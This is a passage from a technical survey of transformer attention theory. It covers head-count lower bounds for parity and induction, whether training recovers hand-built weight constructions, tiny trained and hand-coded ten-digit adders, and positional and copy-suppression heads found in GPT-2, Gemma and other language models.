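To get the signs right, the matrix needs rank 5. If $t$ is $-1$ at position $j$ and $+1$ elsewhere, then $Q=6s_j$, so the function equals $s_j$. Reversing all the signs in either block reverses the sign of $Q$, and combining those cases removes every term of the network's polynomial except the $s_it_j$ terms. Multiplying the matrix by each of the five vectors $t$ described above gives five columns, and the dot product of column $j$ with $s$ must have the sign $s_j$ for all 32 choices of $s$. The $j$-th entry of column $j$ must therefore be larger than the absolute values of the other four combined. Five columns with this property form an invertible matrix, so the original matrix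 cannot have rank 4, and the function needs at least three heads.

An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found these theorems. Viswanathan and colleagues specified the architecture and the question, and the model worked for about nine and a half hours without further human input or web search. The ten-bit function came from a separate search they started, which first found a 128-bit example. All the results have proofs checked in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics, and people checked that the formal statements match the claims.

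### What makes parity easier

The need for $n$ heads depends on the linear readout. Hsu and Xu replace it with a polynomial of degree $D$ and prove that the number of heads times $D$ must be at least the threshold degree. For symmetric functions, a product equal to the threshold degree is also enough. Parity of 100 bits has threshold degree 100, so it takes 100 heads with a linear readout, ten heads with a readout of degree 10, or one head with a readout of degree 100. Their model has no position encodings. *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (Hsu, 2026) covers models with position encodings, a query determined by the last bit, and a ratio of two polynomials as the readout. For these models, the number of heads times the degree must be at least $n/4$.

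A feed-forward layer can do the same job if its size grows with $n$. One head with uniform attention computes the proportion of ones, and about $n$ hidden units can turn that into a zigzag between 0 and 1. A fixed-size layer isn't enough. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove this using the average number of single-bit flips that change the output, taken over all inputs. For parity the average is $n$, because every flip changes the answer. For any fixed one-layer transformer, it is at most $\sqrt n$ times a power of $\log n$.

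More layers remove the obstacle. Kozachinskiy and colleagues construct a four-layer softmax transformer that computes parity at every length, with or without a causal mask and without layer normalisation. Two layers are the minimum, but the known two-layer constructions use unusual components. Chiang and Cholak's has a position encoding that depends on the length of the input, and the one by Yang and colleagues has hard attention and a layer normalisation that adds no constant to the variance.

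Width doesn't help with parity, but it can replace a second head on other tasks. Hsu and Xu consider a layer whose output must let one linear classifier read the smallest number in a list and another read the largest. For 20,001 numbers between 1 and 100 million, they prove that a single head's width multiplied by its bits per coordinate must be at least about 10,000. Two heads can do it with 148 coordinates and whole-number entries.

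This is because a single head has to give each number one attention weight for both tasks. Among any 100 million numbers, at least 10,000 have weights that consistently rise or fall as the numbers increase. The larger numbers outweigh the smallest if the weights rise, and the smaller ones outweigh the largest if the weights fall. The value vectors then have to be very distinct for the classifier to find the right number. One head can do both tasks if every number has a one-hot value vector, but each vector then needs 100 million coordinates.

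### Induction in one layer

Completing the induction pattern in one layer runs into a limit on information. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that a single layer needs

$$\text{heads}\times\text{width}\times\text{bits of precision}\ \ge\ \text{a constant}\times n$$

for sequences of length $n$, even with only three different tokens.

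The proof turns the network into a conversation. Alice has $k$ bits, and Bob has a number $i$ and wants to know Alice's $i$-th bit. If only Alice may send a message, she needs at least $k$ bits, because she doesn't know which one Bob wants. They write the sequence

$$e_1,\ f_1,\ e_2,\ f_2,\ \dots,\ e_k,\ f_k,\ ?$$

where the $f$'s are Alice's bits, and Bob sets $e_i$ to "?" and the other $e$'s to 0. The token that followed the earlier "?" is the bit he wants.

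Bob can run the network without seeing Alice's tokens. For each head, he needs only the weighted average of her value vectors and the logarithm of their total weight before normalisation. Alice can send these in a number of bits proportional to width times precision. If the network solves the task, her messages for all the heads must together contain at least $k$ bits, so the number of heads times width times precision must be at least proportional to $k$.

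Because Bob can apply any function to the attention output, a feed-forward layer after attention doesn't help, whatever its size, but greater width does. Hampe and colleagues show this for a similar task, looking up a key in a list where each value follows its key. Their single head copies the whole sequence into one vector. The value vector at each position is a one-hot code for that position, and the attention weight encodes the token. If dog, bites and man have the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the scores are $\ln1$, $\ln2$ and $\ln3$, and the head writes $(\tfrac16,\tfrac26,\tfrac36)$. Feed-forward layers then do the lookup. For a vocabulary of $N$ tokens, the width is $2N+2$, and heads times width times precision is within a constant factor of the minimum, which grows as $N\log N$.

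A second attention layer makes this width unnecessary. As in the Markov-chain construction, the first layer copies each key to the position of its value, and the second finds the matching key. Hampe and colleagues do this with only seven coordinates, one head per layer and about $\log N$ bits of precision. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) uses the same two steps for the basic induction pattern, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the two-layer result to Markov chains of any order.

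### Narrow heads

The remaining bound concerns the number of coordinates in a query or key, often called the rank of the head. In *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers*, Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2025) study nearest-neighbour search, where the task is to output whichever of several $d$-dimensional unit vectors is closest to a given unit vector $y$. One head can do this to any accuracy if its queries and keys also have $d$ coordinates. The closest vector has the largest dot product with $y$, so the head uses the dot products, multiplied by a large constant, as its scores.

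If the keys have only $r$ coordinates, each head sees only an $r$-dimensional projection of the candidates. Amsel and colleagues prove that many such heads don't make up for this. With just two candidates at right angles to each other, reaching a mean squared error below a constant times $1/d$ takes more than

$$C\cdot 2^{\,d-(r+1)\log_2(2d/r)}$$

heads, where $C$ is a fixed constant. For the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2, $d=768$ and $r=64$, the exponent is about 470. The theorem lets each head compute its attention weights from the projection in any way at all, so rotary encodings or added position vectors cannot avoid it. Heads that select a fixed position don't face this problem, since the quadratic score needs only three coordinates.

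Wider queries and keys remove the obstacle for nearest-neighbour search. Adding a second, non-linear layer also removes it for short sequences, using a number of narrow heads that grows only polynomially in $d$. Amsel and colleagues conjecture that for long sequences no amount of depth can replace full-width queries and keys.

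## Whether training finds the constructed weights

Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the prediction error, so it may never reach the constructed weights. Researchers test this by training a network on a task with a known construction and comparing the trained network with the constructed one. They can't just compare the weights number by number, because many sets of weights compute the same function.

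### When two sets of weights are the same construction

Attention scores depend only on the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, and for any invertible matrix $M$,

$$(M^{-1}W_Q)^\top(M^\top W_K)=W_Q^\top W_K ,$$

so changing the basis shared by queries and keys leaves every score as it was. In the "dog bites man" example, the positive head had a query of 5 and a key of 1 at its target. A query of 1 and a key of 5 would do exactly the same thing. Value and output matrices have the same freedom.

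In the smallest GPT-2, queries have 64 coordinates, so $M$ alone gives each head 4,096 free numbers. The 12 heads in a layer can also be ordered in about 479 million ways. Rotary encodings remove most of the freedom in $M$, because $M$ must then commute with the rotations. This means it can only rotate and scale each pair of coordinates, which leaves 64 free numbers.

Even the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ can differ between heads with the same attention map, since adding a constant to a whole row of scores doesn't change the softmax. "Training found the construction" can therefore only mean that the trained heads, in some order, have the same attention maps and value-output matrices as the constructed ones. This is a stronger claim than computing the same function, since heads with different maps can add up to the same output.

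### Three heads, three groups of positions

The construction in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* gives each head one group of offsets to average and one matrix to apply to the result. Yüksel and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer with three heads on this task, using 9,000 sequences over a vocabulary of 50 tokens. The groups were offsets 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12, and each group's matrix was 1.7 times as large as that of the next group back. The heads did not divide up the work from the start:

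| Training step | Where the three heads attend |
|---|---|
| 0 | Evenly over all visible positions |
| 60 | All three mainly to offsets 1–4 |
| 300 | Two to offsets 1–4, one to offsets 5–8 |
| 1,000 | One head to each group |

The final maps nearly match those of the construction, although other ways of splitting the sum would have given equally good predictions. The trained heads attend less to the current token than the constructed ones do, since the residual stream already supplies it. The predictions develop in the same order as the maps, first approaching those of a network that can see only four tokens, then eight, then twelve.

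#### Why equal heads learn only one pattern

In a simplified version of the network, Yüksel and colleagues set the value matrices to zero and drew the initial attention weights from the range $[-u,u]$. Smaller values of $u$ slowed learning. With $u=0$, the network learned the first pattern and then stopped improving.

Heads that start identical receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. Together they act as a single head with a larger value matrix, so they can apply only one matrix to one weighted average of positions. In a regression version of the task with one offset per group, the squared error is a sum with one term for each pattern. For matrices of size 2.89, 1.7 and 1, the terms are 8.35, 2.89 and 1. Identical heads remove only the first term, leaving 3.89 of the original 12.24 however long training lasts.

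Small initial differences between heads are enough for them to diverge during training. Yüksel and colleagues prove that heads whose weights start within $\varepsilon$ of each other stay close for a time proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Making $\varepsilon$ a hundred times smaller therefore lengthens this guaranteed period by only a fixed amount.

#### Cancellation during training

When one head begins to leave the shared pattern, its value matrix changes before its attention does. It is then already applying part of the second group's matrix while still looking at the first group's position, which adds an unwanted term to the prediction. The other heads cancel this term. If the departing head has value matrix $V'$ and still puts weight $a$ on the old position, the best value matrix for each of the remaining $h-1$ heads is

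$$V=\frac{A_1-aV'}{h-1},$$

where $A_1$ is the matrix that belongs at that position. The contributions then add up to $(h-1)V+aV'=A_1$, as they should. For example, with three heads and $a=0.6$, suppose $V'$ contains half of the second matrix, $0.5A_2$. Each of the other two heads then needs $-0.15A_2$.

As the departing head's attention moves to its new position, $a$ falls to zero and the negative terms disappear. Yüksel and colleagues observed these negative terms both in simulations of the regression version and in the stripped-down transformer. So cancelling heads can appear during training even when the final solution has none.

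#### What changes the outcome

The number of patterns a network learns depends on the amount of training data. With only 600 sequences, the network attended mainly to the first two groups and gave the third very little weight, even after it had begun to fit noise. A network trained on too few examples can therefore learn only part of a construction that correctly solves the task.

When all three groups mattered equally, the network learned one first, by chance, and then the other two together. When the offsets in a group had target weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the heads attended more to the offset with the larger weight. The heads still started together and separated later when Yüksel and colleagues reversed the order of importance, used a different optimiser or supplied unlimited data. When the groups overlapped, several sparse solutions existed, and networks with three and four heads learned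 the patterns in different orders.

### A task with only one possible map

For some tasks, only one attention map works. In *InfoFlow*, Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer, one-head transformer with learned position vectors to output the sum of the first three of ten tokens, each a pair of random numbers. An extra token at the end of the sequence collected the information. After training on 50,000 examples, the error was close to zero, and the extra token gave a weight of one third to each of the first three positions and none to the others, whatever the tokens were.

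A positional head has to use equal weights here. Its output depends on the tokens only through $a_1x_1+a_2x_2+\dots+a_{10}x_{10}$. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ differed, changing $x_1$ and $x_2$ could alter $x_1+x_2+x_3$ while leaving this weighted sum the same, and no later layer could recover the right answer. The experiment therefore shows that training solved the task, but not which of several solutions training tends to find.

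Yu and colleagues also tested how many heads a network needs. Their targets add up $D$ separate searches over pairs of tokens, and their theory predicts $D$ heads in each of two layers. For $D$ from 2 to 5, networks with one head fewer in either layer had errors 100 to 1,000 times larger than networks with the predicted number.

### Reading an induction head from its weights

The two-layer construction for induction uses one positional head and one content-based head. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer to complete lists of item-label pairs, and found this mechanism in its weights.

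Their method multiplies the weight matrices by the embeddings on both sides. If the columns of $P$ are the 32 position vectors, then

$$P^\top W_K^\top W_Q P$$

is a $32\times32$ table of the scores that positions give one another, and it is the same for any basis of queries and keys. In the first layer, the entries for the previous position dominate this table. In the second layer, the largest entries match the current token with the token that the first head copied. The output layer then reads what the second head retrieved. Some noise remains from the random starting weights and from training, but the maps and copies are those of the construction.

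Muşat and colleagues also explain why such a simple structure appears. They analyze a simplified network with $28D^2$ weights, where $D$ is the length of each item vector, under training that starts from zero weights and uses the exact average gradient. They assume that rotating all the item vectors together doesn't change how likely the data are. The average gradient then has the same symmetry, so each block of weights that compares items stays a multiple of the identity matrix. The same argument applies to labels and positions, so training stays within a space of 19 dimensions, whatever $D$ is.

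Only three of the 19 numbers grew large in the experiments. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one matches the question with the copied item, and one outputs the retrieved label. Training these three alone gave almost the same learning curve, slightly faster. The time until they emerge, which can't be predicted from the construction, grows with the square of the context length, so a list twice as long takes about four times as much training.

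For some tasks, several induction mechanisms give the right answers. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* finds that the starting weights then determine which one training reaches, and that sharp boundaries separate the regions of starting weights that lead to each. Not finding a particular construction in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that training can't find it.

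### Regression in the context

An early experiment of this kind comes from *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*. Von Oswald and colleagues gave a network examples $(x_i,y_i)$ of a linear rule and asked for the output at a new input $x$. Their construction performs one step of gradient descent on the squared error. Starting from a rule that always predicts zero, a step with learning rate $\eta$ on $N$ examples leads to the prediction

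$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

A head with linear attention computes this directly, with $x_i\cdot x$ as the score and $y_i$ as the value. For the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ of the rule $y=2x$ and the new input 3, the formula gives $\tfrac{\eta}{2}(2\cdot3+4\cdot6)=15\eta$, which equals the correct answer, 6, when $\eta=0.4$.

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single linear attention layer on random rules, with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs. Its loss matched that of one gradient step with the best learning rate, and its errors also matched on inputs and rules larger than those in training. After they corrected for scale, the trained weights matched the constructed ones. Averaging the two sets of weights did not change the loss.

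With more layers, the trained networks beat the corresponding number of ordinary gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues explained the difference by a better algorithm that training had found. Before each gradient step, it replaces every input $x_j$ by $(I-\gamma XX^\top)x_j$, where the columns of $X$ are the inputs. This shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most, so that one learning rate suits all directions better. The behaviour of networks with five layers, each with its own weights, matched this algorithm closely, but averaging the trained and constructed weights now raised the loss. The match was weaker with softmax and layer normalisation.

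They also tested the first step of their construction, which merges each input with its label. When inputs and labels were separate tokens, a two-layer network learned to perform one gradient step, but training took about ten times as long. Shortly before the loss fell, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive only to the next token, as the merging head requires. Training worked only with softmax in the first layer, although the published merging matrices are exact only without it.

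Ahn and colleagues later proved that the best weights for one linear layer perform a preconditioned gradient step, in which a matrix fitted to the distribution of the inputs replaces the single learning rate. When the input coordinates are independent and equally spread, as in von Oswald and colleagues' experiment, this matrix is a multiple of the identity and the step is ordinary gradient descent. For other inputs, training should generally find weights that differ from the original construction.

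### Parity: easy to write down, hard to learn

Networks trained on parity usually fail to learn it, even though Chiang and Cholak constructed weights that compute it. Kozachinskiy and colleagues point out that ordinary training can't reach Yang and colleagues' version, which uses hard attention. A small change to an attention score usually leaves the output of hard attention unchanged, so the gradient gives no direction for improving the queries and keys. This can't explain why training also fails to find the softmax constructions.

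In 2024, Hahn and Rofin linked the difficulty to sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that change the answer. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) describes earlier work in which the loss oscillates strongly near some of the key weights, and argues that functions like parity need a feed-forward layer with high curvature.

In the one-layer construction with a zigzag feed-forward layer, for example, the zigzag for 100 bits has to switch between 0 and 1 every time the proportion of ones rises by 0.01. If a small change to the weights shifts the proportion by 0.01, almost every answer is wrong, so a network close to the right weights for parity may be no better than a random one. For majority, the same shift changes the answer only for strings with exactly 50 ones, about 8% of the total, so a network close to the right weights is already mostly right.

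#### How much of weight space computes parity

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, measured the difficulty by volume. They draw a network's weights at random and require its output to clear a fixed margin before it counts as an answer. For a network of width $D$ with $L$ layers, and layer normalisation without an added constant, they prove that with probability 1 there are at least

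$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

strings of length $N$ for which no single flip changes the answer, once $N$ is large enough. Parity has no such strings. The weights that compute it at arbitrarily long lengths therefore have zero volume.

If layer normalisation adds a constant, as it does in practice, the limit is stricter. One flipped bit then changes the output by at most a constant times $1/N$, so a fixed network can't keep a fixed margin on any function that varies with the input. Kozachinskiy and colleagues' four-layer network for parity is consistent with this limit, because they accept any lead over the wrong answer, however small.

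The theorem is less informative about short inputs. For the width and depth of the smallest GPT-2, the bound is about $N^{27}$. This is more than the number of possible strings until $N$ passes 200, so the theorem can't apply to inputs shorter than that.

The zero-volume argument also applies to returning the first bit, which is easy to learn. One positional head can do this, and Kövér and colleagues found that trained transformers learn it reliably at moderate lengths. On very long inputs the head fails because bounded scores cannot keep its weight on one position. Zero volume therefore can't by itself explain why training fails on parity at lengths where it succeeds on the first bit. The steepness of the zigzag explains that difference better, because 100-bit parity has sensitivity 100, compared with 1 for the first bit.

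Kövér and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. Randomly initialised networks had sensitivities heavily concentrated near zero, and the bias persisted after training. Networks trained on majority reached the right sensitivities, but those trained on parity never did. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the weights for majority have positive volume.

### Adding ten-digit numbers

Addition has many constructions, and training can solve it too. AdderBoard is a public ranking of the smallest transformers that add two ten-digit numbers. Papailiopoulos started it in 2026, after asking two coding agents to train the smallest adder they could. They returned networks with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters, and other people soon went much lower:

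| Date | Smallest hand-coded entry | Smallest trained entry |
|---|---|---|
| Late February 2026 | 36 parameters | 311 parameters |
| April 2026 | 10 parameters | 62 parameters |

Smaller networks exist outside the April table. In *MicroAdder*, Zarechnev (2026) trained one with 57 parameters. *TinyAdder* has nine hand-set parameters, though its author admits to stretching the rules.

#### What the ranking counts

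An entry must contain self-attention and write the sum one token at a time. The code that runs it must be generic and can't do any carrying outside the network. The entry must add at least 99% of 10,000 random pairs of numbers correctly, and the checking program also tests ten edge cases.

The ranking counts each distinct parameter once, even if the network uses it in many places, and does not count fixed position encodings. A network with ten parameters can therefore have many more than ten non-zero weights. One parameter can also hold a lot of information if the arithmetic is precise enough, and some entries use 64-bit numbers. The ratio of trained to hand-coded parameters, about six in April, is therefore only a rough measure of how much extra capacity a network needs when its weights are trained rather than hand-coded.

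Passing the test is also weaker than an existence proof, which would have to cover all $10^{20}$ pairs. Random pairs hardly ever contain the hardest cases. A digit pair passes on an incoming carry without creating one itself only if its digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. The probability that a carry starts at the lowest digit and passes through all nine others in this way is about $4.5\times10^{-10}$.

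#### How the hand-coded entries use position

Digits at the same place in the two numbers are always the same distance apart, so positional heads can bring them together. The four smallest hand-coded entries use rotary encodings with a period of 19 tokens. The entries with 50 and 66 parameters have two heads, a circular position code with a period of 11, and queries rotated by two angles.

A period of 11 suits a layout where each number takes ten tokens, lowest digit first, and a separator follows:

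$$x_0\ \dots\ x_9\ +\ y_0\ \dots\ y_9\ =\ z_0\ z_1\ \dots$$

The digits $x_i$, $y_i$ and $z_i$ then share one position code. When the network is about to write $z_i$, the current token is $z_{i-1}$. A head that rotates its query one step forward attends equally to $x_i$ and $y_i$, because $z_i$ doesn't exist yet. A head that leaves its query alone attends to $x_{i-1}$, $y_{i-1}$ and $z_{i-1}$. The residual stream also contains $z_{i-1}$, so a feed-forward layer can work out

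$$x_{i-1}+y_{i-1}-z_{i-1},$$

which is 9 or 10 if there was a carry and $-1$ or 0 if there wasn't. For 58 + 67, the network first writes 5. Then $8+7-5=10$ signals a carry, and the next digit is the last digit of $5+6+1=12$, which is 2.

The entry with 36 parameters uses ALiBi's distance penalty with a slope of $\ln10$, so every step back divides the attention weight by 10. If a head has no other term in its scores and reads the digits 3, 4, 7, it outputs

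$$\frac{100\cdot7+10\cdot4+1\cdot3}{111}=\frac{743}{111}.$$

The attention weights have turned the digits into the number 743, up to a fixed factor.

#### What the trained adders learned

Zarechnev's 57-parameter network resembles the hand-coded ones, partly because its design forces it to. Queries and keys are computed only from the three position coordinates, and values only from the two token coordinates. The head therefore has to attend by position, and training only determines which positions it attends to. The position code is also fixed. Zarechnev took the idea of a learned rotation between queries and keys from a hand-coded adder with 40 parameters.

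The choice of training examples mattered as much as the design. Long carries are rare in random sums, so Zarechnev made up to 80% of the early examples carry-heavy and then lowered the share on a fixed schedule. Earlier, with fewer carries and a schedule that reacted to accuracy, about one run in ten succeeded. After the change, all three runs with a 74-parameter network succeeded.

Zarechnev reports that trained networks have 1.43 times as many parameters as hand-coded ones, but this compares a 57-parameter trained network with older constructions of 36 to 40 parameters. The trained network has 5.7 times as many parameters as the ten-parameter entry.

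The trained networks don't all use the same mechanism. Reducing the parameters from 67 to 57 meant using one matrix for the values, the output and part of the feed-forward layer. According to Zarechnev, the smaller network handled carries in a qualitatively different way, passing them along through the digits it had already written. Both networks answered every test sum correctly, so accuracy alone wouldn't reveal the difference.

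## Positional and cancelling heads in trained language models

The networks in the last section learned tasks for which hand-built weights already existed. Language models learn to predict text, and nobody plans what each head should do. Researchers have still found heads in them that resemble the hand-built ones, though the resemblance is clearer for positional heads than for cancelling ones.

### Heads that attend to a fixed offset

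In an early survey, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied translation models whose encoder, the half that reads the source sentence, has 48 heads. They called a head positional if its largest attention weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice that position was always the word directly before or after, and the largest weight averaged more than 0.8.

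Voita and colleagues then removed heads by training a switch for each one, with a penalty for every switch left on. An English–Russian model reduced to 10 of its 48 encoder heads translated almost as well as the full model. Heads with a recognisable function, including the positional ones, were the last to be removed.

The 90% criterion measures where a head attends but doesn't explain why. A head that follows grammar also often attends to neighbouring tokens. In the same data, adjectives are at their most common distance from the noun in 72% to 80% of cases. *WavePrune* (2026) uses a stricter definition of a head fixed on one offset, requiring a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$ on that offset at nearly every position, but even a head that doesn't use position can produce a sharp attention map.

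Ziming Liu (2026), in *Sparse attention 2*, trained such a head by accident. The model had one attention layer, two-dimensional embeddings and no position encoding, and its task was to output the first of two tokens. The embeddings settled on a circle, and the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ came out close to $-200$ times the identity. The score is then

$$s_{ij}\approx-200\,x_i^\top x_j ,$$

which is lowest when a token meets itself. The head therefore attends to the other token, and on these inputs it would pass as a previous-token head. On longer inputs it still avoids the current token but can't tell the earlier ones apart. Liu calls it an "unattention head". It isn't a cancelling head, because it lowers an attention score and subtracts nothing from the output.

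### Rotary heads compared with the construction

A better test is to examine how a head produces its map. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) did this for Gemma 7B, a language model with rotary encodings, in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* In the rotary construction, the query and key align exactly at the target, so the score there is the largest possible for vectors of their lengths, $\lVert q\rVert\lVert k\rVert/\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}$.

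Barbero and colleagues compared the actual scores with this maximum for a few tokens. In two heads that attend to the current token, the scores reached 70% to 91% of it. They called this "strikingly similar" to their construction, but the previous-token head reached only 18% to 45%. That head still works because its score for the previous token was at least 10.6 higher than for the current one, which limits the current token's weight to about 0.003%. Softmax concentrates attention on one token when its score is far above the others, and a head with long queries and keys can produce that gap without aligning them exactly.

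The construction correctly predicted which frequencies the heads use. The fastest rotation turns by one radian per token, so a match at one offset becomes a mismatch at the next. Gemma's positional heads rely mostly on these fast rotations, although the model as a whole uses the slow ones much more. Barbero and colleagues could find positional heads just by looking for high frequencies.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, explain how a trained head can give all tokens nearly the same key, as the construction requires. Trained embeddings aren't one-hot, but they lie roughly on a cone, so they share a large component along its axis. In these heads, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ mostly read that shared component. The score then depends almost entirely on distance:

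$$s_{ij}\approx\sum_l a_l\cos\big(\theta_l(i-j)+\varphi_l\big),$$

where $\theta_l$ are the rotary frequencies and $a_l$ and $\varphi_l$ hardly change from token to token. Cheng and colleagues found such heads in Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B. In the Qwen model, some attend zero, one or two places back and others more than 500. The pattern survived when they fed the models random tokens, which is good evidence that it doesn't come from regularities in the text.

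Other heads combine position and content. Gemma 7B has a head that attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. An apostrophe one place back scores about 7, the start token about 2, and everything else roughly zero or less. Fast rotations pick out the previous position. A slow rotation, which turns only about a quarter circle over 8,000 tokens, separates the start token from the rest.

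### Swapping sentences

Urrutia and colleagues turned their definitions of positional and symbolic behaviour into a test for whole models. The prompt contains 256 sentences such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one of the names. They swap two sentences and measure the head's average attention to the two places, $(d_i,d_j)$ before the swap and $(d_i',d_j')$ after it. The scores are cosines:

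$$\text{positional}=\cos\big((d_i',d_j'),(d_i,d_j)\big),\qquad \text{symbolic}=\cos\big((d_i',d_j'),(d_j,d_i)\big).$$

If a head attends to the two positions in a 9 to 1 ratio both before and after the swap, its positional score is 1 and its symbolic score is 0.22. If the swap reverses the ratio, its positional score is 0.22 and its symbolic score is 1. The final scores are averages over many swaps, with more weight on those where $d_i$ and $d_j$ differ most.

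In Gemma-2-2B, heads in early layers were mostly positional and heads in late layers mostly symbolic. Within a head, fairly high rotary frequencies behaved positionally and low ones symbolically. At the highest frequencies, some heads scored high on both measures, a pattern associated with nearly uniform attention. Urrutia and colleagues report the same link between frequency and behaviour in models from the Qwen-2 and Llama-3 families.

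They also found that heads with a high positional score tend to have a low symbolic one, and take this as strong support for their exclusion theorem. Much of that correlation follows from how the scores are defined. If a head starts with all its weight on one of the two places, so that $(d_i,d_j)$ is proportional to $(1,0)$, the two scores are $d_i'/r$ and $d_j'/r$ with $r=\sqrt{d_i'^2+d_j'^2}$. Their squares add up to 1 whatever the head does after the swap, so a higher score on one means a lower score on the other. The difference between early and late layers is more informative, because it doesn't follow from the formula.

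A head's type also depends on the input. Heads behaved mostly symbolically when the question concerned the first sentence, and gradually became more positional as the answer moved towards the end of the list.

### Replacing heads by fixed maps

If a head ignores the tokens, a fixed attention map should be able to replace the one it computes. Thornton (2026) tested this on the GPT-2 family in *Commutator-Based Symmetry Analysis Identifies Replaceable Attention Heads in Transformers*. The paper averages each head's attention map over sample texts and measures how close the average comes to depending only on the distance between positions. It classes heads that come close as positional and those far from it as content heads. It then replaces each positional head's map with a fixed one that has one weight per offset, scaled so that each row sums to 1, and leaves the value and output matrices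 unchanged.

As controls, he gave an equal number of content heads either a uniform map or their own average map. The table shows perplexity on held-out text, divided by that of the unmodified model:

| Model | Heads replaced | Positional heads, one weight per offset | Content heads, uniform map | Content heads, own average map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 5 of 72 | 1.017 | 1.444 | 1.015 |
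| GPT-2 small | 7 of 144 | 1.025 | 1.889 | 0.998 |
| GPT-2 medium | 4 of 384 | 1.000 | 1.015 | 1.001 |
| GPT-2 large | 11 of 720 | 0.997 | 1.054 | 1.001 |

In GPT-2 small, replacing the six most clearly positional heads together raised perplexity by only 0.3%, and one borderline head caused the rest of the increase. In the newer Gemma-2-2B, replacing ten positional heads left perplexity almost unchanged (a ratio of 0.998), while replacing ten content heads the same way raised it by 12.8%.

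The last column shows that the content heads also did well with a fixed map, provided it was their own average. Thornton's measure tests whether a map depends only on distance, which is a stricter condition than not depending on the tokens. Some of these heads may therefore fail his test but still be positional in the sense used here, as a head that always attended to the first token would be. Or they may respond to content, but too rarely to affect the average over a handful of test texts. For example, if a head mattered only when a rare phrase recurred, fixing its map might barely change the average.

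Deleting a head is a different test from replacing it. Deleting a single head from GPT-2 small raised perplexity by an average of 2.75% for positional heads and 2.89% for content heads. The outputs of positional heads therefore matter about as much as those of content heads, even though the positional heads' attention barely depends on the tokens.

### Two heads with opposite signs

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found both positional and cancelling heads in small one-layer models. Their data come from a hidden Markov process, which moves between three states that the model never sees. Each state tends to emit its own token. At every step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$. What a token reveals about the current state shrinks with every step since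 it appeared, so a token $n$ places back should count in proportion to

$$(1-3x)^n .$$

For $x=0.15$, the factors for the last three steps are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17. The trained models' attention weights fell off with distance at this rate and hardly depended on the tokens. The value vectors carried the information about which token had appeared.

For $x$ above one third, the process usually leaves its current state, so evidence for a state now is evidence against it one step later. With $x=0.45$, the factors after one, two and three steps are $-0.35$, $0.12$ and $-0.04$. A single softmax head can't produce alternating signs, and one-head models predicted worse. Models with two heads learned value vectors that pointed in opposite directions, and the difference between the two heads had the alternating pattern. Training produced this cancelling pair because the task needs negative weights.

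### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the best-studied opposing head in a language model, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small (counting from zero). After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers that word's score in the final prediction, which leaves more probability for "war".

McDougall and colleagues checked the mechanism in the weights. They passed each token's embedding through the first feed-forward layer, the head's value-output matrix and the unembedding. For 84.7% of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten that the head suppressed most. To check the attention scores, they used the direction that represents predicting a token as the query. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, that query scored highest on the same token in the context.

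GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so the head might just be matching similar vectors. In a control that also used the token's processed embedding as the query, the match was much weaker.

They then deleted everything the head does except this mechanism. What remained accounted for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions over ordinary web text. This test is demanding because it covers the whole range of text, not just sentences chosen to show the behaviour.

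The constructed pair works in parallel in one layer and cancels unwanted terms exactly. In copy suppression, head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7) instead acts on a prediction made by earlier layers, finds the predicted token by content, and only weakens the prediction. In one test sentence, John and Mary visit a shop, and the text stops just before the name of the person Mary gives milk to. Three heads copy "John" to the output. Head 10.7 and a similar head in the next layer lower the score for "John", but not enough to change the answer.

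Other researchers had already found heads that oppose the right answer on particular tasks, including "anti-induction" heads, which suppress the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Head 10.7 has the highest score in GPT-2 small for both anti-induction and suppressing names, so the two behaviours probably share a mechanism. McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 medium and weaker cases in the Pythia models, but they don't know why such heads form. The heads may correct overconfidence, since removing head 10.7's direct effect turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident.

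### Why the split between heads isn't unique

Only the sum of the heads' outputs reaches the residual stream. For positional heads with attention maps $A^h$ and value-output matrices $M_h$, the layer adds

$$\sum_j K_{ij}\,x_j,\qquad K_{ij}=\sum_h A^h_{ij}M_h .$$

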